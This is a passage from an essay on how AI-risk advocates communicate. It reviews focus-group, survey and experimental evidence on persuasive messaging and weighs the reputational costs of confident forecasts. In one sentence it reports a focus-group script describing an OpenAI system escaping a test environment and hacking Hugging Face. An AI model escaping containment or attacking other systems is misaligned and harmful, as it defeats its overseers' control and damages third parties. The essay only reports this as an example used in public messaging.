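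The study, written by people who work in campaigning and advocacy, concludes that advocates should talk about jobs and children to build demand for laws that would also reduce the larger risks. But the test only ranked the messages against one another. A message that comes last may still persuade people, and a message about jobs may win votes for retraining schemes that do nothing to prevent extinction. Respondents also reported what might make them act, which may not match what they would do.

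The advice also raises Leahy and Alfour's question, because a campaigner who mostly fears extinction but talks only about children gives her audience a false idea of why she is there. She could avoid this by mentioning both.

In the summer of 2026, the polling company Engagious tried such a combination in focus groups of liberal and conservative Americans (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The scripts moved from present harms to possible catastrophes and then to proposed laws. In July, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script instead described how an OpenAI system had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of this,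 many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

This suggests that an event can persuade people who distrust the experts. But the company also changed other parts of the script, gave no sample size, and used small groups that weren't randomly assigned to the two rounds. The participants in July also supported all six proposed laws whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, Priya may not need to persuade the public about extinction to win support for safety tests, but she would need to for a ban.

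For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which 815 Americans gave their opinions of AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Most read neutral explanations of AI. Some of these explanations described AI in human terms, such as saying that a system "thinks", but this wording made no substantial difference to readers' opinions. The other 97 participants read articles about AI's dangers, including one that compared it to nuclear weapons, and their opinions changed substantially. The experiment measured only immediate effects. It also didn't vary how confident the writer sounded, so it doesn't test what Soares says about shame.

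Kestin and Soares studied a live audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. In identical surveys before and after the event, 89 of the roughly 180 people there estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similar if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered theirs, and the rest didn't change.

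These people had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Some may have raised their answers because others in the room seemed to expect it. Still, most of the people who came to hear a very blunt warning and answered both surveys weren't put off by it, though this is weak evidence about people who would never attend.

Less formal tests add little evidence. In an online pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading, but some may have said so to be polite. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy" poll whose results confused the people who ran it.

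None of these studies tested officials, so advocates still depend on stories like the one about the dinner. A better test of Soares's advice would use four versions of a briefing, in which the speaker warns about either extinction or terrorism, either confidently or apologetically. Soares would be right about content if officials responded better to the extinction warnings however the speaker delivered them, and right about manner if they responded better to confidence on either subject.

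### What confident assertion can cost

A confident speaker may get listeners to defer instead of think. Soares suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. This is a fair reply to someone who calls the danger absurd, but it supports only the claim that the risk is serious. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. After the Harvard event, the median answer in the audience was between 60% and 80%. The two surveys worded the question differently, and AI improved a great deal between them, but listeners who simply deferred to researchers would have answered much closer to 5%.

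Newcomers changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer and none gave a lower one, and their confidence also rose more than anyone else's. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. A good argument would produce this pattern because newcomers have more to learn, but a bad argument could also produce it because newcomers are worse at finding mistakes. Their increased confidence doesn't help show whether the argument was good.

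Bluntness can also make opponents less willing to listen, especially when speakers condemn people as well as actions. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader urged others to call people in the AI industry evil, and another brought up Adolf Eichmann. A safety researcher at OpenAI, one of the people the critics most needed to reach, replied that he was happy to talk to people who disagreed with him but would not accept comparisons with Nazis. Priya can follow Soares's advice and tell the senator that AI may kill everyone without insulting the people who build it.

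Finally, a confident forecast can fail, and this can hurt the forecaster's credibility more than if she had been less confident. Suppose the senator thinks Priya is as likely to be a good judge of AI as a poor one. When a good judge calls something 90% likely, it happens 90% of the time, compared with 40% for a poor judge. If Priya gives a 90% chance that AI will do most office work by 2028 and it doesn't, the probability that she is a good judge falls from 50% to about 14%. If it does, the probability rises to 69%. Now suppose she had said 50% instead, and that such forecasts come true 50% of the time for a good judge and still 40% for a poor one. A failure would have lowered the probability only to about 45%, and a success would have raised it only to 56%.

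A speaker who exaggerates her confidence takes a bad risk with her reputation, especially when she forecasts extinction. She can lose credibility over the forecast but can't gain any, because nobody will be left to credit her if it comes true. She can protect herself by giving the probability she believes and by also making some predictions that people can check sooner. She can still state flatly the things she is sure of, such as that companies are trying to build systems they don't yet know how to control.

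Staying silent can also damage an advocate's credibility. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay imagined an AI disaster on the scale of the 11 September attacks, after which safety researchers tell the government they had expected something like it, and the government asks why they never said so.
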